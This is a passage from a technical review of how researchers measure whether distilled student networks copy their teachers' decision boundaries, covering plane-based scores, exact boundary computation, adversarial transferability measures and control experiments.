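The score can also drop sharply at particular network sizes. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths, set by a number k that is 64 in the standard design, and gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. As k grew, the test error fell until k = 4, rose to a peak at about k = 10, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak came near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can first fit nearly all its training data, including the wrong labels.

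Near this threshold, the decision regions broke up into many small pieces. Somepalli and colleagues measured this fragmentation by counting the connected regions on each plane and averaging over 1,000 planes. The fragmentation score peaked sharply near the threshold, where the reproducibility score dropped, so the pieces fell in different places from one run to the next. Very narrow and very wide networks were much more reproducible. Even without wrong labels, fragmentation had a small peak around k = 7 and reproducibility dipped slightly.

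The wider networks had fewer fragments even though they also fitted nearly all the wrong labels, which suggests that the fragments were not just pockets that a network needs around each wrongly labelled image. Somepalli and colleagues measured how far one could move from an image in random directions before the label changed. Beyond k = 10 this distance increased even for the wrongly labelled images, while the test error fell. So the pockets grew as the networks improved, which suggests that most of the error at the threshold came from unstable fragments elsewhere.

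A student whose size puts it near the threshold may therefore score low against its teacher because its regions are unstable under any training, rather than because it imitated the teacher poorly. A high score between two very narrow networks may only mean that both learned a crude version of the task. The fragmentation score can help diagnose instability, but it describes one network at a time, so it can't show whether two networks with seven regions each have them in the same places.

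### Distilled students

Somepalli and colleagues then applied the reproducibility score to distillation. For each pair of teacher and student architectures, they compared the teacher with a distilled student and with a student trained ordinarily from the same initial weights. In almost every pair, the distilled student agreed more with the teacher. The teachers included a ViT pretrained on ImageNet. Ojha and colleagues later used the same kind of score on images unlike those used for distillation.

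Matching the starting values rules out the possibility that the distilled student merely began closer to the teacher. But distillation may still make a student's regions more regular, and so more like those of any well-trained network. This is a serious possibility, because adding SAM to SGD raised ResNet-18's score from 83.7% to 87.2% with no teacher involved. A swapped-teacher control, in which a second student learns from a different teacher, would separate this effect from copying a particular teacher. Without that control, the experiment shows that distillation brought the regions closer together, but not that the student learned anything specific to its teacher. Much of the disagreement with Stanton and colleagues over how faithfully students copy therefore remains open.

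Two ResNet-18 models trained separately with SGD reach 83.7% agreement, even though neither is trained to imitate the other. A ResNet-18 student that reaches 84% agreement with a ResNet-18 teacher therefore matches the teacher about as well as a retrained copy of the teacher would.

### How much can a plane show?

A plane covers two of the 3,072 dimensions, and it can easily miss the direction in which the boundary is closest. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into pieces within which each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) gives the distance from an input to the boundary between two classes within one piece:

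distance = |g| / ‖w‖

Here g is the difference between the two logits at that input, and w is the list of weights that determines how g changes with the input. Movement within a plane changes g only through the part of w that lies in the plane. For a randomly oriented plane in 3,072 dimensions, that part is typically about 1/39 of the full length, so a flat boundary at a distance of 0.25 would appear to be about 10 away. The factor will differ for planes through photographs, which are not randomly oriented, but the images on them can still look far from any boundary when an adversarial example is very close. Two networks could therefore agree on most of the plane and still have quite different boundaries in the directions that matter for adversarial examples.

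The inputs on a plane are also unnatural. They are true blends of the three images only inside the triangle the images form, which fills at most half of the rectangle that encloses them, or at most about 35% once the margins are included. Outside the triangle, at least one image has a negative weight, so it is partly subtracted from the others, and some pixel values may fall outside the normal range. Such inputs often have no correct label, and two networks that classify every real photograph identically could reasonably differ on them.

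Somepalli and colleagues chose blends because of earlier work on mixup, a method that trains networks on blends of two images and their labels. That work suggested that decision boundaries have meaningful structure between training images. They compared networks trained with and without mixup. The plots looked similar, and the scores were 0.774 for ResNet-18 and 0.808 for ViT. This is some evidence that ordinary training already shapes the regions between images. However, two ordinary runs of ResNet-18 with SGD had a higher score of 0.837, so mixup may have had more effect than the plots suggest.

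The 1.25 million labelled points also make the score look more precise than it is. Neighbouring points on a plane are nearly identical images, and if the networks agree on one, they will probably agree on the next. If ρ is the average correlation between points on the same plane, they are worth only about

1,250,000 / (1 + 2,499ρ)

independent points. This is 5,000 if ρ is 0.1 and 1,000 if ρ is 0.5, so the effective sample is much nearer to 500 than to 1.25 million. Suppose agreement varies between planes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average over 500 planes then has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points. That would be small enough to confirm the effect of SAM on ResNet-18, but not the 0.3-point difference between Adam and SGD for VGG-19. Extra planes also can't show how much the score would change with new training runs, and Somepalli and colleagues used only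 a few runs per design.

Finally, R measures shared area, and most of a large region's area is far from its boundary. Suppose one network divides a square plane with a vertical line halfway across, and the other with a vertical line further right by 5% of the plane's width. The boundaries never touch, yet R is 0.95. Both networks also usually classify the three training images correctly, so they tend to agree near those images because both learned the task. Unlike kappa, R does not correct for this. Counting only points near at least one network's boundary would make R more sensitive to the boundary's position.

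### Exact boundaries on a plane

A grid can miss details smaller than the gaps between its points. With 50 points along each side, the gaps are about 2% of the rectangle's width. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid with an exact calculation for piecewise linear networks.

Many such networks use units that compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. On a plane, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the plane into polygons. Within each polygon, the first layer's output is a linear function of position on the plane, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines there and cut the polygon into smaller ones. SplineCam repeats this for every layer. The logits are also linear within each final polygon, so the points where two classes tie form a straight segment. Joining these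 segments gives the exact decision boundary, apart from rounding error.

The calculation is practical for single planes. For a network that distinguishes tabby cats from Egyptian cats, each of three planes took 5 to 14 minutes to compute and contained roughly 60,000 to 120,000 polygons. Humayun and colleagues also followed the boundary during training. On two planes it hardly moved between epochs 50 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then shifted suddenly before epoch 150, and on one of them it left the plotted area. The agreement between two networks' boundaries could therefore depend on when their training stopped.

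With exact boundaries for both teacher and student, one could measure the distance between the two curves instead of the area where the labels match. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to study individual networks and didn't make this comparison. SplineCam doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because every boundary point it finds is still a combination of the three chosen images. It also can't compute exact boundaries for a standard ViT, which is not piecewise linear.

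Humayun and colleagues suggest that one plane may be enough to describe the polygons around an image. They placed 20 small planes at random angles through each of five images and calculated the average polygon size on each plane. These averages varied 13 to 30 times less than the sizes of individual polygons on a plane. But averages over many polygons vary less than single polygons do, so this is weak evidence that the planes were alike. Similar polygon sizes also wouldn't show that the decision boundary runs through the same places.

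*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* extends the exact description from planes to any number of dimensions. It proves that once the domain of a piecewise linear network has been divided into finitely many parts on which the network is linear, the boundary between two classes consists of finitely many flat pieces. When the full division would take too long, upper and lower bounds on the difference between the two classes' logits confine the boundary to a zone that shrinks as the division becomes finer.

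### The size of the boundary

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) sampled the full input space, rather than planes, to estimate the size of a network's decision boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, this size is a 3,071-dimensional counterpart of surface area. They considered a thin shell that extends a distance ε to either side of the boundary. If the boundary has size S and ε is small, the shell's volume is about 2εS, so measuring that volume gives an estimate of S up to a constant factor.

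They drew 100,000 random points and searched for an adversarial example within ε of each, using a fast method that changes every pixel by the same small amount. The share of successful searches estimates the share of the sampled space that the shell fills. The sampling error depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions. The search can fail even when the boundary is close, so the estimate is in principle a lower bound.

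Burfitt and colleagues sampled three areas: the whole space of images, small cubes around the training images, and small cubes around boundary points between pairs of training images from different classes. Results for the whole space were too noisy to be informative. This fits the finding that networks' outputs are nearly constant there, so the search has little to guide it. They then varied the rate of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. For convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the rate that gave the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

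These estimates cover directions that planes miss, but they describe each network separately. A student's boundary could be the same size as its teacher's but lie somewhere else. A clear difference in size would be more informative, because two networks with the same regions must have boundaries of the same size. The comparison would still require a search that works equally well on both networks, since a student whose boundary is harder to find would appear to have a smaller one.

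## Searching for the boundary: distance, direction and shared errors

Planes through photographs usually miss the nearest part of a classifier's boundary, but researchers can search for it directly. The search starts at an image, changes the pixels in whichever direction weakens the current label fastest, and stops once the label changes. Running the same search on a teacher and a student gives a boundary point for each network, and researchers can compare the two points' distances and directions from the image. They can also take an image that has crossed one network's boundary and check whether the other network misclassifies it too.

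### Boundary supporting samples

Heo and colleagues designed a search of this kind for distillation. It takes an image x from one class, the base class, and moves it towards a chosen target class. At each step it calculates the gap between the two classes' logits:

L(x) = b(x) − k(x)

Here b(x) is the logit of the base class and k(x) that of the target class. L is positive while the base class leads, zero when the two tie, and negative once the target class is ahead. The search lowers L with steps of the form

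xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η · (L(xᵢ) + ε) · ∇L(xᵢ) / ‖∇L(xᵢ)‖

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Dividing it by its length leaves only the direction, so each step has length η · (L + ε). Heo and colleagues set η to 0.3. Steps are long while the base class is far ahead and shorten near the boundary. They adapted the rule from DeepFool, an earlier search that can take extremely long steps where the gradient is small.

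The small constant ε gets the image across the boundary. After one step, the new gap is approximately

L · (1 − η‖∇L‖) − ηε‖∇L‖

If ε were zero and η‖∇L‖ lay between 0 and 1, each step would remove a fixed share of the gap, and the image would approach the boundary without ever crossing it. Suppose instead that ε is 0.05, L starts at 2, and L falls by 2 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 1 unit away. The gap goes from 2 to 0.77, 0.28, 0.08, 0.002 and finally −0.03. The image crosses on the fifth step and ends up 1.01 units from where it began.

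If L turns negative, the search has succeeded, and the altered image is a boundary supporting sample. Heo and colleagues discard the attempt if a third class overtakes both the base and the target class, because the image has then entered a region between them. They also discard it if the image hasn't crossed the boundary after a set number of steps (10 in their distillation experiments).

They trained the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities on the teacher's boundary supporting samples as well as on the ordinary images. From each batch of 256 images, they chose up to 64 that both networks classified correctly, preferring those on which the two networks' probabilities differed most. They drew the target class at random, giving more weight to classes to which the teacher assigned higher probability. The weight of the loss term for the boundary supporting samples fell to zero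 three quarters of the way through training, because keeping the term until the end reduced accuracy.

### MagSim and AngSim

To compare two networks, Heo and colleagues run the search on both, from the same image to the same target class. Let t be the displacement from the image to the teacher's boundary supporting sample, and s the displacement to the student's. The two scores are

MagSim = average of min(‖t‖, ‖s‖) / max(‖t‖, ‖s‖)

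AngSim = average of (t · s) / (‖t‖ · ‖s‖)

where the averages run over images and target classes. MagSim is the shorter distance divided by the longer one. AngSim is the cosine of the angle between the two displacements.

Two examples with two-dimensional inputs show how the scores differ. Suppose the teacher's and student's boundaries are parallel lines at distances of 1 and 1.25 from the input. Both searches go in the same direction, so AngSim is 1 and MagSim is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Now suppose both lines are at distance 1, but the directions to them differ by 60 degrees. Then MagSim is 1 and AngSim is 0.5. These lines cross, and the gap between them grows without limit away from the crossing, even though MagSim is 1.

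Neither score has an obvious zero point. If the two distances were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and the same maximum, MagSim would average 0.5. Heo and colleagues give both scores a range of 0 to 1, but a cosine can be negative. For example, AngSim is −1 if an image lies in a narrow strip and the teacher's search exits the strip on the left while the student's exits on the right.

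### Results on CIFAR-10

The teacher was a ResNet-26 with 92.55% accuracy, and the students were the smaller ResNet-8 and ResNet-14. Heo and colleagues trained each student in three ways: on labels alone, with ordinary distillation, and with distillation plus boundary supporting samples. They ran each setup ten times and averaged the results.

| Student | Training | MagSim | AngSim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
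| ResNet-8 | Labels only | 0.520 | 0.184 | 86.02% |
| ResNet-8 | Distillation | 0.694 | 0.183 | 86.66% |
| ResNet-8 | Distillation and boundary samples | 0.704 | 0.202 | 87.32% |
| ResNet-14 | Labels only | 0.658 | 0.213 | 89.11% |
| ResNet-14 | Distillation | 0.748 | 0.223 | 89.75% |
| ResNet-14 | Distillation and boundary samples | 0.763 | 0.252 | 90.34% |

Ordinary distillation mainly raised MagSim. AngSim didn't improve for ResNet-8 and rose by only 0.01 for ResNet-14. Heo and colleagues conclude that ordinary distillation passes on the distance to the boundary but not the direction, while training on boundary samples passes on both.

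The students trained on labels alone (independent students) provide a baseline. But the experiment has no swapped-teacher control, so it can't rule out that a different good teacher would have raised the scores just as much. The scores also don't track accuracy in any simple way. For ResNet-8, ordinary distillation raised MagSim by 0.17 and accuracy by 0.64 percentage points. Adding boundary samples raised MagSim by only 0.01 and AngSim by 0.02, yet accuracy rose by another 0.66 points.

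The third row for each student also has a built-in advantage, because these students trained on points from the same kind of search that later produced the scores. The scores come from test images, so the students hadn't memorised the points. But they may have learned to resemble the teacher more closely along the paths this search takes than elsewhere.

Heo and colleagues also trained ResNet-8 on other kinds of altered images. Random noise gave 86.73% accuracy, barely more than the 86.66% from ordinary distillation. Three other ways of making adversarial examples gave between 86.94% and 87.06%, and boundary supporting samples gave 87.32%. Moving images towards the boundary therefore helped more than altering them at random, though the differences between the methods are small.

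### Angles in 3,072 dimensions

A cosine of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, which is much closer alignment than chance would produce in a space with many dimensions, where nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. For random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or about 0.018. A value of 0.22 is about twelve standard deviations above that average.

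This comparison makes the student's alignment with the teacher look more impressive than it is, because displacements on photographs aren't random. Networks tend to respond to patterns that span many pixels. If the displacements varied in only 300 independent ways, the standard deviation would be 0.058. The students trained on labels alone are a better baseline, and their AngSim was already 0.18 to 0.21. Most of the alignment therefore comes from learning the same task, and the teacher added at most 0.04.

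A cosine of 0.22 also leaves room for large differences. If the teacher's boundary is flat and lies 1 unit away, reaching it along the student's displacement takes 1/0.22 ≈ 4.5 units. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that at most 1/c² mutually perpendicular directions can all have a cosine of at least c with a given direction. For c = 0.22 the limit is 20, so 20 students could cross their boundaries in mutually perpendicular directions and still each score 0.22 against the same teacher.

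However, two boundaries can be close together even when the cosine is low. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients at the same image were almost perpendicular. They also plotted the networks' boundaries on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was the gradient of VGG-16, one of the five networks, and the other was a random perpendicular direction. The edges of the regions that the networks labelled correctly lined up well. A gradient describes how a network's output changes right at the image, so small irregularities there can change its direction without moving the boundary much. The plot covers only one plane through one photograph, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

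### Failed and misleading searches

MagSim also depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose we triple every logit of the network in the earlier example, where the boundary was 1 unit away. L now starts at 6, so the first step is 0.3 × 6.05 ≈ 1.8 units long. This step moves the image far past the boundary, and the search accepts the point where it lands. Comparing the original network with its tripled copy gives a MagSim of 1.01/1.8 ≈ 0.56, although their boundaries are identical.

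This is another possible explanation for the CIFAR-10 results. Distillation trains a student to reproduce its teacher's confidence, which tends to make the two networks' logits change at similar rates. The search would then overshoot by similar amounts in both networks, and MagSim could rise even if the boundary had hardly moved. Heo and colleagues assume that η‖∇L‖ is below 1, which would prevent such jumps, but the step rule doesn't guarantee this.

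One remedy is to go back and forth across the boundary to locate the crossing point precisely. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, do this with DeepDIG, a method that uses two autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it). The first learns to turn an image of one class, such as "automobile", into a similar image that the classifier labels "bird". The second turns that result into another similar image that the classifier labels "automobile". The two outputs lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG then tests the image halfway between them, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats this until the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. The attempt fails if a halfway image falls into a third class.

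For cars and birds from CIFAR-10, DeepDIG succeeded in 71% of attempts on a ResNet and 74% on a GoogleNet. When Karimi and colleagues ran the halving procedure on random pairs of real images, it succeeded in only 12% and 14%. The procedure fails only when it enters a third class, so the line from a car to a bird usually seems to pass through one. For the digits 1 and 2 from MNIST, DeepDIG succeeded in about 99% of attempts on both networks, while halving between random pairs succeeded in 79% and 48%.

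The two procedures also find different boundary points. Points found between random pairs look like two overlaid pictures, while those from DeepDIG look like ordinary examples, except that the CIFAR-10 images lose their colours. A student could match its teacher on one set of points but not on the other. Karimi and colleagues used DeepDIG to describe single networks, but the same points could also be used to compare two.

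Failed searches are a problem for MagSim and AngSim too, because a discarded search leaves no displacement to compare. The scores therefore cover only images for which both searches succeed, leaving out those that are far from the target class or have a third class in the way. If the student's searches fail more often than the teacher's, the networks differ in a way that neither score measures.

Even a perfect search stops at the first crossing. If the student has an isolated patch of "dog" far inside its "cat" region, a search that starts elsewhere and reaches another part of the boundary first will never find the patch. In the plot by Liu and colleagues, for example, VGG-16 had a small hole in the region it labelled correctly, and none of the other four networks had one there. The largest gap anywhere between two boundaries is called their Hausdorff distance, and only a proven upper limit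 on it would cover the parts that searches miss.

### The gap along a shared line

Tramèr and colleagues avoided comparing two separate searches. They moved away from an image along a single line and recorded where each model's label first changed. For models f and g, an image x and a direction d, the gap between the boundaries is

gap = |distance to f's boundary along d − distance to g's boundary along d|

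In the example with parallel lines, the gap along the teacher's direction is 0.25. When the lines are at 60 degrees, the teacher's boundary is 1 unit away along its own direction and the student's is 1/cos 60° = 2 units away, so the gap is 1. This measure captures a difference in angle that MagSim misses. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits once the direction is fixed.

Tramèr and colleagues searched along three kinds of direction. The "legitimate" direction runs from an image to the nearest test image of another class, the "adversarial" direction to an adversarial example for the first model, and the third to a random input that the first model puts in another class. They moved along each line in steps of 0.05 until the label changed. They trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), a support vector machine (which looks for the widest margin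 between classes) and a neural network on both MNIST and DREBIN, a collection of harmless and malicious Android apps.

For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first model's boundary. On MNIST, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away in the legitimate direction, and the gaps between it and the other models' boundaries were below 1. Between two neural networks, the average gap in the adversarial direction was 0.32, and the first network's boundary was 1.64 away. The support vector machine was an exception. When it was the first model, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, probably because it handled multiple classes as a set of separate yes-or-no questions.

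None of these models had imitated another, and some weren't neural networks, so a small gap between a teacher and student is unremarkable on an easy dataset like MNIST. Training the second network to resist adversarial examples widened the gap only from 0.32 to 0.63. An image would need to move about 2.27 units (1.64 + 0.63) to cross both boundaries, and the adversarial examples in the experiment moved 5.

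Tramèr and colleagues also counted the mutually perpendicular directions that lead to an error within 5 units. For one fully connected network trained on MNIST, they found 44 on average, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks also trained on MNIST, they found 15, of which only about 2 fooled the second network.

The measure becomes ambiguous when the two models disagree about the starting image. Each distance is then measured to the edge of a different class's region, and the two boundaries may be unrelated. Hwang, Han and colleagues raise this objection in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022). They also tried the measure on ImageNet networks, where the search often failed to settle on a distance, and they could use it on only eight of them.

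### Shared adversarial examples as a score

Hwang and colleagues proposed counting errors instead of measuring distances. For each image that networks A and B both classify correctly, they make one adversarial example against A and another against B. They then test each example on the other network. If p is the percentage of these tests in which the other network gives a wrong label, averaged over the two directions, their score is

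SAT = log p

SAT stands for "similarity by attack transferability". A small minimum value of p keeps the logarithm finite when no adversarial example transfers. If A and B are identical and the attack always succeeds, p is 100 and SAT is log 100 ≈ 4.6. SAT excludes images that either network gets wrong, so the networks' accuracy does not limit it the way it limits ordinary agreement.

They applied SAT to 69 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using 5,000 images. No pixel could change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They also compared networks with the same architecture to see how much training matters. The table converts the average scores back into percentages.

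| Difference between the networks | SAT, ResNet-50 | SAT, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Whole training regime, such as the type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 architectures, the average SAT was 2.73, or about 15%. The type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, affected the score most. The design of the first layer mattered about as much as the choice of activation function. A SAT of 4.2 would therefore be ordinary between a ResNet-50 student and a ResNet-50 teacher but unusually high between a ResNet and a ViT.

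Paiton and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that the training method affects the boundary's distance and curvature far more than the architecture does. But two boundaries can be equally far from an image in different directions, and SAT is sensitive to direction. Paiton and colleagues also included adversarial training, which changes distances a great deal, while Hwang and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. When the latter compared five ResNet-18 networks with different kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the average SAT was 3.15, close to the figure for different training regimes.

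Adversarial training also lowers the SAT score that a network gets when compared with an exact copy of itself. If adversarial examples made against a robust network fool it only 40% of the time, that score is log 40 ≈ 3.7, which is lower than the score for two ordinary ResNet-50 networks trained from different starting values. Researchers can correct for this by reporting how often the examples fool the network they were made for.

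SAT depends little on the method used to make adversarial examples. On eight networks, scores from the standard method and from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of methods, had a correlation of 0.98. Hwang and colleagues also found SAT more stable than the plane-based score of Somepalli and colleagues. They compared two ImageNet networks on ten different samples, using about the same amount of computation for each measure. The standard deviation was 0.77 percentage points for the transfer rate used to calculate SAT and 1.54 for the agreement on planes. This favours SAT only if the two measures vary by similar amounts between pairs of networks. If SAT also varied half as much between pairs, it would be no better at telling them apart.

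To test whether SAT reflects real differences between networks, Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of each of the 2,346 possible pairs. Pairs with a lower SAT gained more accuracy from averaging, as expected if their errors were more varied. The correlation was −0.32, so SAT explained about a tenth of the variation in the gain.

They then distilled 25 teachers into a small vision transformer to test whether SAT could help choose a teacher. Greater similarity correlated with better students when the teacher was also a transformer (0.70, p = 0.078), but with worse students when it was not (−0.51, p = 0.030). Hwang and colleagues suggest that a student can easily follow a similar teacher, while a very different one keeps it from overfitting. Neither result shows whether distillation moved the student's boundary towards the teacher's.

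### What a shared error depends on

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, object to treating shared adversarial examples as a sign that two networks are similar overall. They argue from the definitions that an altered image fools the second network only if that network's boundary passes between the original and the altered image, wherever the rest of the boundary lies. Two networks could share every error near one photograph and none near another, so the rate of shared errors depends on the choice of test images.

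Examples made against A may fool B more often than examples made against B fool A. This local view explains the asymmetry, because the two sets of examples lie in different places and so test different parts of the boundaries. Earlier researchers had taken the asymmetry as evidence against boundary similarity as an explanation for transfer, since similarity is the same in both directions. SAT averages the two rates, so a pair with 90% one way and 30% the other gets the same score as a pair with 60% both ways.

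To test how predictable transfer is, Katzir and Elovici trained 101 convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in their random starting values. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images against one network and tried them on the other 100. On average, an example fooled 8% of the networks. This share varied greatly from image to image, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over all examples but only 2 points among examples from the same image. In a similar experiment with VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, the average was 36%.

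These rates are far below the 69% that Hwang and colleagues found for ResNet-50 networks with different starting values. The datasets and architectures differ, but so does the distance the images travel past the boundary, and a transfer rate means little without knowing that distance. Katzir and Elovici used a method that stops each example just past the boundary. Suppose the first network's boundary is 1 unit away and the second's is 1.05. An example that stops at 1.01 fools only the first network, while one that continues to 2 fools both. A search for the nearest crossing also favours directions in which the first network's boundary is unusually close, so a second network's boundary will often lie a little further out.

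Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of examples against two VGG-19 networks and tried both sets on 100 other networks. The outcomes matched in 80% of cases. After they removed the examples that had fooled none of the 100 networks, the figure fell to 27%. They conclude that nobody can predict whether a given example will fool an unknown network, even if they know its architecture and training data.

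The fall to 27% overstates how unpredictable transfer is, because the removed examples were all ones on which the two sets agreed. Correcting for chance is fairer. If examples from both networks succeeded independently 36% of the time, the outcomes would match in 0.36² + 0.64² ≈ 54% of cases. Agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57. Transfer is therefore partly predictable, but too uncertain for an attacker who must succeed. Uncertainty about single examples matters less for a measure like SAT, since an average over thousands of images can still be stable, though it covers only the places that the examples reach.

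An experiment with random forests raises a more serious problem for SAT. Katzir and Elovici tried their MNIST examples on 100 of these forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. The examples fooled 74% of the forests but only 8% of the other convolutional networks. If transfer measured similarity, a convolutional network would resemble a random forest far more than it resembles a retrained copy of itself. More likely, the forests' boundaries lie so close to the images that many small changes push an image across. A fair comparison would subtract the errors that the second classifier makes after random changes of the same size.

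Two networks can also share errors because of the data, even if the networks are not especially alike. Tramèr and colleagues took pictures of 3s and 7s and moved each one a fixed distance towards the other class, parallel to the line between the average 3 and the average 7. They worked out this change without using a model, yet it cut the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from nearly 100% to 76%. Any student that learns to tell 3s from 7s is therefore likely to share some of these errors with its teacher, even if it never saw the teacher's outputs.

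However, Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which two vulnerable models share no such errors. On the original 3s and 7s, a linear and a quadratic classifier were both more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of the adversarial examples for one fooled the other. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A quadratic classifier can use this pattern by multiplying the two values, but a linear classifier can't, because neither pixel predicts the class by itself. After retraining, flipping the sign of those pixels fooled the quadratic classifier but not the linear one, and the linear classifier's adversarial examples no longer fooled the quadratic one. Shared errors can thus reveal whether two models rely on the same features, provided that the task can be solved in more than one way.

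The second network's label is also informative. Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples that one ImageNet network would put in a particular wrong class, and another network gave the same wrong label at most 4% of the time. Examples made to get any wrong label fooled the other network in 61% to 95% of cases. An unusual wrong label that a student shares with its teacher is therefore stronger evidence of copying than a shared failure. The rate of shared labels also depends on how the examples are made. Those made against four of the networks at once got the intended label from the fifth in 11% to 46% of cases. Ojha and colleagues counted errors of this kind to see what students inherit, and model owners look for them as "fingerprints" of a copy.

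## Distillation experiments with controls

A distilled student usually agrees with its teacher on most inputs, but so do many networks trained without one. To estimate how much of the agreement comes from distillation, researchers also compare the teacher with control networks, which resemble the student but lack some or all of the teacher's influence. The estimate depends heavily on which control they choose.

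### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is an independent student, a network with the distilled student's architecture trained on the true labels alone. Only agreement with the teacher beyond this network's level can come from distillation.

A stricter control starts from the teacher's initial weights and is trained on the same data in a different order. If the distilled student also starts from those weights, a shared starting point can't explain why the student agrees with the teacher more than the control does.

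Both controls train on hard labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1. A distilled student trains on softer targets, which can make a network more accurate even if they contain no useful information. A more accurate student tends to agree more with an accurate teacher. The third control therefore keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with a uniform target, 1/K for each of K classes. With ten classes and a weight of 10% on the uniform target, the student trains towards 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. This is equivalent to label smoothing, a common way to reduce overconfidence.

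A uniform target is the same for every image, whereas a real teacher might give a blurry image of a cat some probability of being a fox. Almost any good teacher would do that, so the swapped-teacher control distills a second student in the same way from a different teacher and compares it with the first teacher. If both students match the first teacher equally well, there is no evidence that the first student learned anything specific to its own teacher.

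Suppose a teacher agrees with its own student on 85% of test images, with another teacher's student on 84%, and with an independent student on 78%. Distillation raised agreement by 7 percentage points, but only 1 of those points depends on which teacher the student had. Comparing the two distilled students is fair only if they are about equally accurate, and it is not very informative if their teachers are almost identical.

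### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Research with these controls largely began with Stanton and colleagues, who used swapped teachers to interpret top-1 agreement. In their main experiments, the students trained only on the teacher's outputs, which should help them copy the teacher closely.

The first experiment used an easy task, with LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, as both teacher and student. The teacher trained on only 200 MNIST images and reached 84% to 86% accuracy. A teacher trained on the full set would have been over 99% accurate and would have agreed with almost any good student. The student then learned from the teacher's outputs on all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 images from a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set. Since the teacher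 was wrong on about 15% of that set, the student must have given the same wrong label for more than nine tenths of the teacher's errors.

Distillation was much less faithful on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-56 as both teacher and student, test agreement stayed below 80%, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation data. The extra images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, and matching the teacher more closely reduced this advantage.

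Agreement was higher when the teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks. Training with ordinary flips and crops of the images gave 84.5% agreement at a temperature of 4. Training on the teacher's outputs for blends of two images gave the best result, about 86%. These figures overstate what the student learned from its particular teacher, because students of other teachers often agreed with that teacher nearly as much. However, averaging five networks removes many of their individual quirks, so two such ensembles are probably quite alike, and swapping them is a weaker test than swapping single networks.

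Stanton and colleagues then investigated why students fell short. A lack of capacity couldn't be the main reason, since a student with its teacher's architecture could in principle match it exactly. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only 2 to 3 points. VGG networks had the same problem, as did ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet (86% agreement with a single teacher) and networks that classified film reviews (also 86%). To test whether students needed to see the teacher's outputs on images the teacher hadn't memorised, the researchers trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and distilled them on the other half, on the same half, or on both. Agreement still reached only about 85%.

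The students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. When these images included random rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a single ResNet-56 teacher on only about 60% of them. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000.

A perfect solution existed in that experiment, because a student with the teacher's weights would have matched it everywhere. To see whether training could find this solution, Stanton and colleagues started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

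θ = λ · θ(teacher) + (1 − λ) · θ(random)

At λ = 0.25 or less, training converged to a poor solution and the student disagreed with the teacher on many training images. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights instead of its final ones gave 77.1% test agreement, about the same as the 77.2% from a random start. These students therefore had the capacity to copy their teacher, but ordinary training achieved this only when they started close to the teacher's final weights.

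### Teachers with little to pass on

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, applied two of the controls on a much larger scale, training 4,189 networks on images, sounds and text. In their main experiments, the students had the same architecture and initial weights as the teacher. One control also started from these weights but trained on labels, with the data in a different order from the teacher's. The other trained with a uniform target. They counted a result as transfer only if distillation significantly improved most of their similarity measures over both controls.

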